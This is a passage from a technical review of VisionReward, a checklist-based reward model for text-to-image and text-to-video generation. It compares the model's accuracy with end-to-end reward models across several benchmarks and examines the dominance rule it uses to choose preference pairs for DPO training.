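The question with the largest physics weight can count against a video that shows what the user asked for. MonetBench, Xu and colleagues' set of test prompts, has a category for surreal scenes, such as floating islands in the sky. A video that shows these islands faithfully may get a "no" on "Is the video content part of the physical world?" and miss out on 0.394 points.

The questions about the prompt partly offset this. Suppose one clip shows the islands in the sky and meets every requirement, for 2.348 points. Another puts them in the sea, so it meets only most of the requirements but counts as physical, for 1.394 + 0.394 = 1.788. With all other answers equal, the faithful clip still scores 0.560 higher. But if both clips meet the whole prompt and the VLM accepts only one as physical, the more ordinary clip scores 0.394 higher, and the formula predicts that 60% of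 people will prefer it, which there is little reason to believe for a surreal prompt.

The weight probably reflects the clips used for the fit. For an ordinary prompt, a clip that doesn't look like part of the physical world is likely to be badly broken, and people reject it for that. The regression can't separate broken clips from deliberate fantasy, because the same question covers both. The label "physics" is also misleading. No other physics question has a weight, so a higher physics score means only that more clips got a "yes" on this one. It doesn't show that objects fall or collide more correctly.

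### Auditing ten thousand choices

Xu and colleagues applied the checklist to 10,000 preference pairs sampled from the Pick-a-Pic dataset. They looked for differences in 18 sub-dimensions, each measured by the average share of "yes" answers. They also trained the generator SDXL on Pick-a-Pic with Diffusion-DPO, a version of DPO for image generators, and examined the images it made from the same 10,000 prompts. They report biases in several sub-dimensions, both in the human choices and in the trained generator.

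This is a good use of the checklist, since a single overall score could not show which properties had shifted. The audit uses shares of "yes" answers instead of weights, so the problems with zero weights don't affect it. Random mistakes by the VLM also matter less over so many pairs, and the standard error of the average difference for any one question is at most one percentage point. But leakage doesn't average out. If answers about color partly reflect sharpness, a preference for sharp pictures will look like a preference for color.

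Calling the differences biases is also a judgment that the answers alone can't justify. If people choose brighter pictures, brightness may be what they want. It becomes a problem if it outweighs something they care about more, or if the generator exaggerates it.

Kao and colleagues give a smaller example from AutoRubric-T2I. For a prompt about a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, a generator trained on HPSv3 added a person who was not in the prompt, and HPSv3 still scored the picture highly. Under the learned rules, the picture scored well on visual quality but poorly on prompt details and structure, which shows where the fault lies. The team also suggests that people could find biases directly from the weights, such as too little weight on culturally diverse styles. That works only if one of the rules covers such styles, because otherwise there is no weight to inspect.

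### From a diagnosis to a better clip

Answers can also guide improvements to the prompt, as in *VQQA* (Song, Pfister and Song, 2026). Given the prompt and the finished clip, a VLM writes questions about possible faults. The system scores the clip from 0 to 100 on each question, and a language model uses the low-scoring answers to rewrite the prompt. The generator then makes a new clip, and the process repeats, usually for four rounds. Finally, a VLM rates every clip against the original prompt, and the system selects the highest-rated one.

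On the benchmark T2V-CompBench, this raised the average score of the generator CogVideoX-5B from 41.9% to 53.5%. Generating five clips from the original prompt and letting the same VLM, Gemini 3 Pro, pick the best gave 47.3%, so just over half of the improvement came from something other than selection. These comparisons don't show how much the questions contributed, because the VLM might also have improved the prompt without them, by watching the clip and describing what was wrong.

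In a more direct test, Song and colleagues had GPT-5.2 extract a list of known flaws from existing written rationales for a set of clips. The questions covered 96.6% of the flaws, and the answers gave a low score to 82.1%. Without questions, the same VLM found 70.2%. So the questions helped, and most of the missed flaws were missed because of the answers rather than gaps in the questions. But a VLM judged the matches, and the reported precision of over 99% measures whether the questions were relevant, not whether the reported flaws were real.

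VQQA's answers were less useful for picking the winning clip. When the team used the average of the answers instead of the separate overall rating, the result fell by 1.9 points. They say this is because an unweighted average misses how the parts work together. So VQQA's answers explain why the prompt changed but not why a particular clip won. VisionReward's answers do determine which clip wins, but its fixed questions are less specific about what to change.

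In VQQA, a language model reads the answers. The people in the VisionReward and AutoRubric-T2I experiments compared pictures or clips, not explanations, and Koh and colleagues used simulated corrections. These results do not show whether people understand a reward model better, or correct it more successfully, when they can see its answers and weights. A study could test this by giving some participants only the scores, others a written rationale, and others the answers with their weights. All of them would then predict how the model would score new clips and pick out the scores that are wrong. A convincing rationale or a neat table of 64 answers might make people more confident without making them more accurate.

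## Accuracy compared with end-to-end preference regression

Comparing two reward models that differ only in how they compute the score shows how much accuracy is lost by using a checklist. Both should start from the same VLM, receive the same frames and train on the same preference pairs. One gets a scoring head and ordinary Bradley-Terry training. The other answers a checklist, and a regression on the preference pairs sets the weight of each question. Both models then predict the same held-out choices.

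VisionReward's VLM also learned from annotators' answers to each question, which complicates the comparison because a scoring head isn't trained on those answers. Researchers could let the question-based model keep this extra data without compensating the end-to-end model, which would show what the design can do. Or they could match the annotation budgets by giving the end-to-end model more preference pairs, which is closer to the choice a developer faces.

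The comparison should use many held-out pairs, all from generators whose outputs neither model trained on. Only pairs that exactly one model gets right help show which model is more accurate. If those make up a quarter of the pairs, it takes about 2,400 pairs in total to distinguish a two-percentage-point gap in accuracy from chance.

Every comparison of VisionReward below fails to meet at least one of these conditions. Two experiments described earlier, Su and colleagues' test of a single yes-or-no question and Koh and colleagues' bird classifier, held the data and the starting network fixed. In both, accuracy was somewhat lower than with an end-to-end network. This suggests that some loss is normal, but neither experiment tested a checklist of preferences.

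### VisionReward's own comparisons

Xu and colleagues tested VisionReward on HPDv2, on the short clips of GenAI-Bench, and on their own MonetBench, which has 500 pairs of images and 1,000 pairs of clips. MonetBench annotators rated each pair from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning no preference, and the average rating decided the winner. The table gives preference accuracy in percent, excluding pairs that people called a tie. All the other models return a score directly.

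| Reward model | HPDv2 (images) | MonetBench (images) | GenAI-Bench (video) | MonetBench (video) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 74.0 | 56.5 | 72.1 | 58.4 |
| PickScore | 79.8 | 57.6 | 75.4 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 73.0 | 62.5 |
| MPS | 83.5 | 50.7 | 67.6 | 58.9 |
| VideoScore | 76.8 | 52.5 | 71.4 | 54.9 |
| VisionReward | 81.7 | 59.5 | 74.4 | 72.1 |

VisionReward is slightly behind the best model in two columns and slightly ahead in a third. On HPDv2, it trails HPSv2 by 1.6 points and MPS by 1.8. Both HPSv2 and VisionReward were trained on data from HPDv2.

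The lead on MonetBench images is too small to count. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is 2.2 points for 60% on 500 pairs, so the 95% margin is about 4.3 points either way. VisionReward leads PickScore by 1.9. Because both models saw the same pairs, the margin on the difference could be narrower, but the lead would be clear only if exactly one of them was right on fewer than about 5% of the pairs. Leaving out ties also shrinks the sample, so the true margins are somewhat wider than these.

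On MonetBench video, by contrast, VisionReward leads HPSv2 by 9.6 points and VideoScore by 17.2, and with 1,000 pairs the margin of error on each accuracy is only about 3 points. The paper's headline claim of a 17.2% advantage over VideoScore comes from this benchmark, while on GenAI-Bench the advantage is 3.0 points.

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to clip length. GenAI-Bench clips last no more than two seconds and MonetBench clips last six, so the MonetBench clips contain more motion, which a model that looks at separate frames will miss. Four of the five competing models in the table are image models, so this probably explains part of the lead, although VideoScore takes whole clips and scored lowest.

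VisionReward also had an advantage because the same three generators made the test clips, the pairs used to set its weights, and nearly all of its training clips. The regression could therefore have learned which faults make people reject clips from these three generators. The test shows that VisionReward predicts preferences well for these generators, but it is much weaker evidence of how well VisionReward would do on new ones.

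Xu and colleagues also varied the number of questions. Accuracy rose as they added questions, and setting the smallest weights to zero afterwards barely lowered it. This supports writing many questions, but the experiment compares VisionReward only with versions of itself that use fewer questions. A new question can help by covering a new property or by making the VLM judge an old one again, which averages out some of its mistakes, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Adding reworded copies of existing questions would separate them. If the copies raised accuracy as much as new questions did, the gain would come from averaging rather than coverage.

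### Retests against VideoReward

VideoReward is a more suitable baseline than the image models because it takes whole clips and learns its three scores end to end from human comparisons. Three teams have since run both models on VideoGen-RewardBench, a set of roughly 25,000 pairs from VideoReward's developers: He and colleagues, while testing VideoScore2; Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RewardVerse*; and Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *IsoVRBench*.

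| Test on VideoGen-RewardBench | Ties | VisionReward | VideoReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, overall preference | kept | 54.3 | 59.7 |
| Tang and colleagues, visual quality | kept | 47.4 | 59.6 |
| Tang and colleagues, match with the prompt | kept | 46.5 | 53.8 |
| Tang and colleagues, visual quality | left out | 59.0 | 75.6 |
| Tang and colleagues, match with the prompt | left out | 61.1 | 72.2 |
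| Li and colleagues, overall preference | left out | 69.0 | 73.2 |

VideoReward is more accurate in every row, and the sample is large enough that chance can't explain the difference. The gap for overall preference is four to five points.

VisionReward's reported accuracy ranges from 46.5% to 69.0%, mostly because the papers measure different things. Keeping ties in the test adds a third possible outcome, which lowers every model's accuracy. The result then also depends on how close two scores must be to count as a tie. For example, He and colleagues count two scores as tied if they differ by less than 5% of the model's range. Tang and colleagues found that many of VisionReward's scores bunch near the top of its range, so this rule probably turns many of its small score differences into ties.

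The kind of label also matters. VideoReward scores visual quality and prompt match separately, and it was trained on labels split the same way. He and colleagues treat VisionReward as having only an overall score. If Tang and colleagues did the same, they compared people's opinions of visual quality alone with a total in which prompt match accounts for 37% of the points. That would explain why the gap is widest for visual quality.

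VideoReward also has an advantage on VideoGen-RewardBench, much as VisionReward does on MonetBench. Tang and colleagues list VideoReward as an upper bound rather than a competing model because, they say, its training data defines the benchmark.

On other data, VisionReward does at least as well in most tests:

- On 1,822 pairs from the dataset T2VQA-DB, He and colleagues measured 37.6% for VisionReward and 36.2% for VideoReward with ties kept, which is too close to call.
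- On the 500 rated clips that He and colleagues held out from their own data, VisionReward's correlation with human marks was 0.47 for visual quality and 0.45 for the match with the prompt, while VideoReward's was 0.46 and 0.48.
- On EvalVerse, a set of clips with ratings for 16 aspects of film-making, Tang and colleagues found that VisionReward had the higher ordinary correlation (0.41 against 0.38) and VideoReward the higher rank correlation (0.40 against 0.35).
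- Li and colleagues found VisionReward 3.9 points ahead on GenAI-Bench and 12.7 ahead on VBench-2.0.

The GenAI-Bench result also works as a check on the original paper. Li and colleagues got 73.8% for VisionReward, where Xu and colleagues had reported 74.4%. (The two papers cite different datasets called GenAI-Bench, but PickScore's figures also agree to within 1.3 points, so the pairs are probably the same.)

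### Predicting the winner without watching the clips

All these benchmarks have a weakness that affects both designs. Li and colleagues built a predictor whose only input is which two generators made each pair of clips. It picks the generator that won more often when the two were compared in the rest of the data. The table gives its accuracy in percent, excluding ties.

| Benchmark | Generator names alone | VideoReward | VisionReward |
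|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 77.4 | 73.2 | 69.0 |
| GenAI-Bench | 74.1 | 69.9 | 73.8 |
| VBench-2.0 | 78.2 | 50.6 | 63.3 |

Predicting preferences from the generators' names alone is more accurate than either reward model on all three benchmarks. This is possible because the generators differ so much in quality. On VideoGen-RewardBench, their win rates range from 16.8% for EasyAnimate v4 to 80.9% for Kling 1.5.

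Better generators do make better clips, so the human labels aren't wrong. But a reward model could reach 70% accuracy or more by recognizing each generator's style, without being able to tell a good clip from a bad one by the same generator. Developers need that ability because best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning compare clips from a single generator.

An end-to-end model is especially likely to rely on which generator made a clip, because training adjusts the whole network to predict human choices and any visible signature of a generator can help. VideoReward shows signs of this. On VBench-2.0, people preferred Sora's clips in 61.9% of their comparisons, but VideoReward, which had no Sora clips in its training data, preferred them in only 47.9%. People preferred CogVideo's clips in 28.1% of their comparisons, but VideoReward, which was trained on clips from that family of generators,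 preferred them in 40.9%. Overall, it overrated the two familiar generators and underrated the two unfamiliar ones, a pattern that Li and colleagues say would arise by chance one time in eight.

In VisionReward, human choices affect only the weights. About sixty weights can store little information about how generators rank, so a checklist should transfer better to new generators, and its lead on VBench-2.0 fits that. But its scores can still depend on which generator made a clip. Suppose that clips from one generator flicker and also have dull colors, odd motion and missing objects. People reject them for all these reasons, but if the VLM answers the flicker questions most reliably, the regression may give flicker some of the weight that belongs to the other defects. The VLM may also learn to answer "the details are rough" when it recognizes the look of a generator whose clips usually have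 rough details.

VisionReward's good result on GenAI-Bench needs the same caution. Li and colleagues ranked nine reward models by how well they could tell a strong generator's clips from a smaller model's, and the order matched the GenAI-Bench ranking exactly.

Different training data can reduce the problem without any checklist. Li and colleagues trained IsoVRM-Q2 with the same architecture and 2-billion-parameter VLM as VideoReward, but on 160,000 automatically constructed pairs instead of human comparisons. In most of these pairs, both clips came from the same generator. IsoVRM-Q2 was 3.8 points more accurate than VideoReward on the full set of VBench-2.0 pairs, but 1.7 points less accurate on VideoGen-RewardBench and 2.0 points less accurate on GenAI-Bench. Changing only the data therefore moved accuracy by two to four points, about the size of the gap between VisionReward and VideoReward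 on VideoGen-RewardBench. Because those two models also learned from different data, a gap that small can't be attributed to the checklist or the scoring head.

### Changing one thing at a time

Li and colleagues tested which kinds of damage reward models can detect. They paired generated clips with copies made worse in one known way, then checked whether each model scored the original higher. They used 1,000 pairs for each of eight kinds of damage, and people confirmed on a sample that the damage was visible. The accuracy figures in the table leave out pairs that a model scored as equal. The last column gives the share of pairs that VisionReward scored as equal, calculated from the published accuracies with and without ties.

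| How the worse clip was made | People | VideoReward | VisionReward | VisionReward ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six segments put in the wrong order | 100 | 61.0 | 47.4 | 42 |
| Frames held, so that motion stutters | 93 | 71.9 | 56.9 | 44 |
| Motion regenerated between fixed frames | 100 | 84.9 | 67.0 | 33 |
| One detail of the prompt changed | 98 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 5 |
| 8 generation steps instead of 50 | 84 | 78.7 | 83.4 | 4 |
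| Smaller generator, same first frame | 98 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 29 |
| Smaller generator | 98 | 78.2 | 89.2 | 3 |
| Smallest generator | 100 | 65.2 | 80.1 | 9 |

VisionReward is better at spotting poor image quality and weaker generators, while VideoReward is better at judging motion and slightly better at checking whether a video matches its prompt. Averaged over the eight rows, VideoReward's accuracy is 73.6% and VisionReward's is 71.3%.

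That average overstates VisionReward's accuracy because it excludes the 21% of pairs that VisionReward scored as ties. If ties count as errors, VisionReward's average falls to 58.0%, while VideoReward's stays at 73.3%. For best-of-N selection, it makes sense to count a tie as half right, since the developer would have to pick at random. VisionReward then averages about 68.5% and VideoReward about 73.5%.

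VisionReward produces so many ties because two clips with the same yes-or-no answers get the same score. Ties are most common when the two clips look most alike. Li and colleagues used a reward model's separate score for the property under test when it had one. If they did this for VisionReward, its motion scores depended on very few questions, because most of the others have a weight of zero.

Using the VLM's probabilities instead of rounded answers would remove most ties. Qwen3-VL-8B tied on about half the pairs when Li and colleagues asked it for a single digit, but on fewer than 1% when they averaged the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. Tang and colleagues saw a similar effect with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which separated 58 of 240 pairs when it wrote out a score and 239 when they computed the score from probabilities. Some ties may be broken incorrectly, but these results suggest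 that rounding causes much of VisionReward's loss of accuracy on similar clips.

VisionReward failed on the stuttering clips even though its checklist includes a direct question about whether movement is smooth. Either the VLM answered that question wrongly, or it answered correctly and the answer had no weight in the score. Giving VisionReward more frames made its results on reordered clips worse. VideoReward improved with more frames, but only to 66.1%, and GPT-4.1 as a direct judge scored 58.9% at its usual setting. People made no mistakes on this task, which neither design has solved.

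### One VLM, with and without written criteria

Tang and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 480 preference pairs, 30 for each of the 16 EvalVerse aspects, once with written criteria and once without. In their full method, the model reads the prompt and the aspect to be judged, then writes a rubric of several themes with weights that sum to 1. It scores the clip from 1 to 5 on each theme, and the final score is the weighted average. The model gives graded marks rather than yes-or-no answers and sets the weights itself, but a reader can still inspect every judgment that the score depends on.

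| Version | Correlation with human marks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric, no training | 0.361 | 0.234 |
| No rubric, trained on the pairs | 0.439 | 0.351 |
| Fixed rubric for each aspect, trained on the pairs | 0.456 | 0.364 |
| Rubric written for each prompt, with joint training | 0.530 | 0.416 |

Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that rubrics help when data are scarce. The full method clearly beats direct scoring, but the version with fixed rubrics, which is closest to VisionReward's fixed list, beats it by only 0.017 and 0.013. Most of the benefit came from jointly training the model to write its own criteria and to score.

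The comparison isn't quite even, because Gemini-3.1-Pro, a much stronger model, drafted the fixed rubrics with access to people's preferences between clips. These rubrics then guided the rest of the training, while the version without a rubric got no such help. With only 480 pairs, any sensible structure is also more likely to help than with hundreds of thousands.

Without training, however, the same VLM did no better with a rubric than with a single overall score. On 240 pairs, it picked the preferred clip 75.4% of the time with a rubric and 79.5% with a single score, a difference small enough to be chance. With Gemini-3.1-Pro, adding a rubric raised the correlation with human marks from 0.49 to 0.59 on a larger set of clips. Criteria may be more useful to a VLM that can judge each one well, but two VLMs tested in different ways aren't enough to establish that.

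### A few thousand comparisons or five million

The two designs need different kinds of data. VisionReward's weights need only a few thousand preference pairs, but its VLM has to learn from detailed judgments of each picture or clip. Those judgments contain far more information than a single vote, but they are slower and more expensive to collect.

Votes are easy to gather in bulk, and an end-to-end model can keep learning from them because training on them adjusts the whole network. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses about 5 million votes for its reward model, covering more than 100 generators and about 14 months. The votes come from the Arena website, where users compare images from competing generators. The paper reports further gains from increasing the number of preference pairs.

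Those gains concern the model's use as a reward for training generators, not its accuracy at predicting preferences, and the two can diverge. For example, IsoVRM-Q2 was less accurate than VideoReward on three of four human-labeled benchmarks, yet when Li and colleagues trained a video generator with each, people preferred the IsoVRM-Q2 version in 56.2% of 240 comparisons. Arena's experience therefore suggests that end-to-end models benefit from far more votes than VisionReward's regression can use, but it doesn't show how many points of accuracy those votes add.

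More votes also don't remove the generator shortcut, because a model can still improve its predictions of votes between competing generators by recognizing which generator made each image. A developer with millions of votes could test the model on held-out votes between images from the same generator, if there are enough of them.

A checklist can need fewer preference comparisons than an end-to-end model to adapt to new tastes or new material, because only its weights are refitted. This works only if the old questions still cover what matters and the VLM can answer them for the new material.

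### Where accuracy could be lost

When VisionReward trails an end-to-end model, the cause could be missing questions, wrong answers, the weighted sum or an older VLM. A developer could separate the first three by having people answer the checklist for a set of preference pairs and then comparing these predictors:

| Predictor | Possible losses |
|---|---|
| Flexible model using people's answers | missing questions |
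| Weighted sum of people's answers | missing questions, the sum |
| Weighted sum of the VLM's answers | missing questions, the sum, wrong answers |

The drop from the first row to the second would measure the accuracy lost by using the sum, and the drop from the second to the third would measure the accuracy lost to wrong answers. The effect of missing questions is harder to isolate. If an end-to-end network beat even the flexible model, it would have to be using information that the checklist leaves out. If it didn't, questions could still be missing, because people see faults that a network doesn't detect.

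For video, the main cause is probably wrong answers from the VLM. In the tests by Pothiraj and colleagues, the same questions predicted human ratings much better when people, rather than the VLM, answered them. The results on the stuttering clips also fit this explanation, since VisionReward did little better than chance even though its checklist covers smooth movement.

The gap is smaller for images. On HPDv2, VisionReward is less than two points behind the best end-to-end model, so the four causes together lower its accuracy there by at most about that much, unless something else about VisionReward offsets part of the loss. The weighted sum may account for some of the gap. Once 4,000 pairs have fixed the weights, training on more pairs can't make the sum penalize a bad hand more in a portrait than in other images, whereas an end-to-end network can keep learning such distinctions.

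The age of VisionReward's VLM, CogVLM2, doesn't explain well why VisionReward is less accurate than HPSv2 or VideoReward. HPSv2 builds on CLIP, which is older than CogVLM2, and VideoReward uses a VLM with only 2 billion parameters. Age better explains why VisionReward trails newer models such as UnifiedReward-2.0-8B, which scores clips without a fixed checklist. Li and colleagues measured that model at 77.5% on VideoGen-RewardBench and 80.5% on GenAI-Bench, seven to nine points ahead of VisionReward. Retraining VisionReward on a current VLM would show how much of that gap is due to age, and it would need no new labels because the new VLM could learn from the annotators' existing answers.

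## Steering a generator through separate dimension scores

A slightly less accurate reward model can still be the better choice if it lets a developer change which qualities the generator learns to produce without collecting new human preferences. If a developer wants livelier clips and the reward model returns only one score, they have to collect comparisons in which people favor lively clips and then retrain the reward model. With VisionReward, they can change how much the VLM's answers count toward the score without retraining the VLM.

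### Changing the score without asking people again

The simplest way to steer the generator is to edit a weight. The VLM's earlier answers stay valid, so rescoring a collection of clips only requires computing a new weighted sum for each. The developer then uses the new scores to pick training pairs and trains the generator on them. In their public code, Xu and colleagues keep the weights in a separate text file, weight.json.

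Setting a question's weight to zero removes it from the score. Someone who makes fantasy clips might drop "Is the video content part of the physical world?", which can lower the score of a clip with a floating island by 0.394 points. But the VLM may also judge the island's movement unrealistic, which lowers the score by another 0.439. Refitting the other weights on the old preference pairs could undo the change, since the regression would shift weight to whichever answers best replace the missing one.

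A developer can also keep all the weights but forbid certain trade-offs, such as gaining steadiness by giving up motion. Gates and vetoes do this inside the reward during reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues do it when they choose pairs for DPO, and they describe the resulting training as "stable and controllable". They do not report editing a weight or dropping a question, then retraining a generator and measuring how its outputs change.

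It is unclear how much changing a question's weight would affect VisionReward's results. DPO learns only from differences among clips the generator already makes. If the camera stands still in nearly all of them, even a tenfold weight on camera motion would change which clip is preferred in only a few pairs. A higher weight also increases the effect of the VLM's mistakes on that question.

### Pairs in which no dimension gets worse

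When Xu and colleagues trained SDXL with DPO on human choices from Pick-a-Pic, the generator improved in some respects but became somewhat less safe and had more trouble with human bodies. If people choose a picture because it is prettier, despite its bad hands, DPO pushes the generator towards bad hands as well as beauty.

The team's remedy is a dominance rule. Let R_k(A) be output A's score on dimension k. A dominates B if

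R_k(A) ≥ R_k(B) for every dimension k.

The method uses ordinary DPO but trains only on pairs in which one output dominates the other, with the dominant output as the winner. It is called MPO, for multi-objective (later multi-dimensional) preference optimization.

Suppose a generator makes three clips of a woman walking through a market. The scores below combine invented checklist answers with VisionReward's real weights, and the clips score the same on the five dimensions not shown.

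| Dimension | Clip A | Clip B | Clip C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 1.394 | 1.394 | 1.394 |
| Stability | 0.421 | 0.395 | 0.126 |
| Preservation | 0.864 | 0.680 | 0.551 |
| Dynamic | 0 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| Sum | 2.679 | 2.521 | 2.123 |

Clip A has the highest total, so choosing by total would rank it above both B and C. But its camera hardly moves, so it scores lower than they do on the dynamic dimension, and the rule rejects both pairs that include it. The only pair left is B over C, where B is steadier, keeps shapes better and has as much camera motion.

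To rank B above A by editing weights instead, the developer would have to more than quadruple the camera-motion weights. Under the dominance rule, multiplying all the weights in a dimension by the same positive number changes nothing, because A's dynamic score stays below B's. The learned balance between dimensions then matters only if the developer also requires a minimum gap in total score. Weights within a dimension still matter, because they determine which of two clips scores higher on it.

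The rule is also strict. A loss of 0.01 on one dimension blocks a pair, however much the clip gains on the others, and one wrong answer can cause that loss. Suppose a clip is at least as good as the other in its pair on eight dimensions, but the VLM has an independent 10% chance of wrongly scoring it lower on each one. Only 43% of such pairs would pass the rule. A developer can make up for this by generating more clips, which takes more computing.

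### Training CogVideoX-2B

In their main video experiment, Xu and colleagues used the dominance rule to choose the roughly 9,400 pairs mentioned earlier. That is about 7% of the roughly 132,000 possible pairs, given four clips for each of about 22,000 prompts. They trained the generator, CogVideoX-2B, on these pairs for about 500 steps, or roughly two passes through the data. They also trained another copy using VideoScore as the reward model. VisionReward then scored the clips that each version made for the MonetBench prompts.

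| Generator | Stability | Dynamic | Physics | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.272 | 0.047 | 0.323 | 0.584 |
| Trained with VideoScore | 0.242 | 0.046 | 0.319 | 0.557 |
| Trained with VisionReward | 0.309 | 0.036 | 0.337 | 0.661 |

Training with VisionReward raised stability by 14% and preservation by 13%, but the dynamic score fell by 23%. That drop is only 0.011 points because the dynamic questions have small weights. If the two dynamic questions with nonzero weights lost "yes" answers equally often, about 7 fewer clips in 100 passed each one (half that if a "no" counts as −1). The main text of the AAAI version omits the table with these results.

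VisionReward's scores are not an independent test of the generator, because VisionReward also selected the training pairs and helped select the best saved version. A generator that had learned to exploit VisionReward's mistakes could show similar gains.

Results on VBench, a separate video benchmark, give some support. After training with VisionReward, the generator's score rose from 68.4 to 71.5 for multiple objects and from 55.6 to 57.6 for scenes. Its score for human actions rose by 0.2, and its score for appearance style fell by 0.2. None of these four scores measures whether the clips became less lively.

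People also compared the clips directly. Xu and colleagues report that the generator trained with VisionReward had a 31.6% higher pairwise win rate than the one trained with VideoScore. It is unclear whether 31.6% is a difference in percentage points or a relative increase. If ties are ignored, the VisionReward generator would have won about 66% of comparisons in the first case and about 57% in the second.

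This result favors VisionReward over VideoScore as a source of training pairs, but it may provide little evidence about the dominance rule. The first version of the paper describes both generators as trained with the rule, which is possible because VideoScore gives five separate scores. The AAAI version describes the VideoScore baseline only as DPO.

### Why motion fell anyway

The rule required the winner's dynamic score in every training pair to be at least as high as the loser's. The average dynamic score could still fall because the rule restricts only which pairs are used and doesn't control what the generator learns from them.

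With the published weights, a clip gets 0.164 points for highly dynamic camera motion, 0.052 for moderate motion, and nothing if the camera barely moves or stands still. A static shot can therefore win against a slow drift without breaking the rule. Static shots are also easier to keep steady, so pairs that reward steadiness can teach the generator to hold the camera still. More such pairs get through when the VLM misjudges camera motion. It is wrong about 13% of the time on whether the motion is highly dynamic and 28% of the time on whether it is more than minimal.

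The rule can't protect object motion, because all four questions about it have a weight of zero. Suppose the woman in the market walks briskly in one clip and barely moves in another, with the same camera motion in both. If the second clip is steadier and the two are otherwise equal, the second dominates, and DPO trains the generator to favour clips like it. The alignment score may block the pair, but only if the prompt asks for walking and the VLM detects that she isn't. The rule can't guard against harmful content in video either, because every clip scores zero on safety.

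These zeros come from the paper's tables, but the released code takes its weights from weight.json, which could differ. A developer should check the object-motion entries in that file before relying on the rule.

One possible fix is to make object motion its own dimension and give one of its questions any positive weight, since the rule ignores a dimension's scale. This needs no new preferences or labels because VisionReward already answers the questions, with accuracies between 67% and 78%. But fewer pairs would pass, and the designers would be imposing their own view that more object motion is never worse, which would be wrong for a prompt about a sleeping cat.

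### With and without the rule

To isolate the effect of the dominance rule, Xu and colleagues trained two versions of a larger generator, CogVideoX-5B, each on about 5,000 pairs, again scored by VisionReward. The first version used ordinary DPO on pairs whose total scores differed by at least 0.8. The second used pairs that met the dominance rule and whose total scores differed by at least 0.6. The lower threshold kept the number of pairs about the same.

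| Dimension | Before training | DPO on the total | DPO with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 1.733 | 1.697 | 1.766 |
| Quality | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.688 |
| Dynamic | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| Physics | 0.344 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| Preservation | 0.653 | 0.741 | 0.721 |
| Other four (by subtraction) | 0.860 | 1.007 | 1.000 |
| Total | 4.303 | 4.515 | 4.573 |

Ordinary DPO made the clips match their prompts less well, but adding the rule made them match better. The 0.069-point difference in alignment is larger than the rule's 0.058-point lead in the total because the version with the rule gained less on preservation. Both versions lost camera motion, with the dynamic score falling by 36% under ordinary DPO and by 21% with the rule.

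The two sets of pairs differed less than you might expect from the two methods. Of the pairs chosen by total score, 3,814 also met the dominance rule and 1,456 did not. The dominance rule selected 5,028 pairs. If both sets came from the same pool of clips, the second set included all 3,814 and replaced the 1,456 pairs that broke the rule with 1,214 that met it but had smaller gaps in total score. Those 1,456 pairs plausibly caused the loss of alignment, since the winner in each was worse on at least one dimension.

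However, the differences are small enough that the experiment needs repeating. The paper gives no margins of error, and the alignment score moves in large steps, so it varies a lot between clips. With one clip for each of MonetBench's 1,000 prompts, chance could plausibly shift the difference in alignment by about 0.05, and a second training run could shift it further.

The team also tried the rule with MaPO, a preference-training method that does not use a frozen copy of the original generator. The total was 4.295 without the rule and 4.321 with it, compared with 4.303 before training. The dynamic score rose slightly with the rule, from 0.053 to 0.055. MaPO barely changed the generator in either case, so these results don't show that the rule protects motion when training has a strong effect.

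A stricter rule did not help. When Xu and colleagues required the winner to score at least as high on each of the 20 sub-dimensions, the total was 4.514, almost the same as with no rule. The stricter rule rejects more pairs, so they had to lower the minimum gap to 0.4 to get 5,000, which probably left more pairs in which the winner was only slightly better. Because the rule and the gap changed together, it is impossible to tell which caused the lower result. The paper's printed algorithm compares outputs question by question, which would be stricter still, but the reported experiments cover only totals, dimensions and sub-dimensions.

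### Dimensions that rise and fall together

The image experiment gives an idea of how separate the dimensions are. Xu and colleagues had SDXL make eight images for each of 63,165 prompts, which yielded 28 pairs per prompt and about 1.77 million pairs in total. About 760,000 of these pairs, or 43%, met the dominance rule.

If the five image dimensions were independent and never tied, far fewer pairs would pass. The chance that the first image wins on all five is (1/2)^5, and the chance that the second does is the same, so

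P(one dominates the other) = 2 × (1/2)^5 = 1/16 ≈ 6%.

Ties explain part of the difference, because the rule allows equal scores. But if the dimensions were independent, about half of all pairs would have to tie on each dimension to reach 43%. That is plausible for safety and emotion, which have only three weighted questions, but less so for composition, quality and fidelity, which have seven to nine each. The dimensions are therefore almost certainly positively correlated.

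Some of this correlation must be real, since a generator's failed attempts are often bad in several ways. Some may come from leakage between the VLM's answers. The count of passing pairs can't be used to separate these causes, but people's answers to the same questions could.

When the dimensions are correlated, many pairs satisfy the rule, but applying it also makes less difference. Training SDXL on pairs chosen by HPSv2, which returns a single score, also raised all four reported VisionReward dimensions. Composition, for example, rose from 0.755 to 0.874, compared with 0.894 for VisionReward with the rule. Training on human choices from Pick-a-Pic raised composition and quality, left fidelity unchanged and lowered the safety and emotion score by 0.001.

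In another test, VisionReward chose all the pairs, either by total score or by the dominance rule, and other models graded the images. The prompts came from DrawBench.

| Version of SDXL | CLIP | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.273 | 5.463 | 0.282 | 22.250 |
| Pairs chosen by total | 0.278 | 5.664 | 0.291 | 22.227 |
| Pairs chosen with the rule | 0.278 | 5.719 | 0.291 | 22.505 |

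The rule did better than choosing by total on two measures and the same on the other two. Choosing by total left PickScore slightly below its starting value. These results are better evidence for the rule than the video scores, because they don't come from VisionReward, the model used to steer the generator. They still don't show that the rule keeps each dimension from getting worse, since each of the four measures gives only one number for the whole image.

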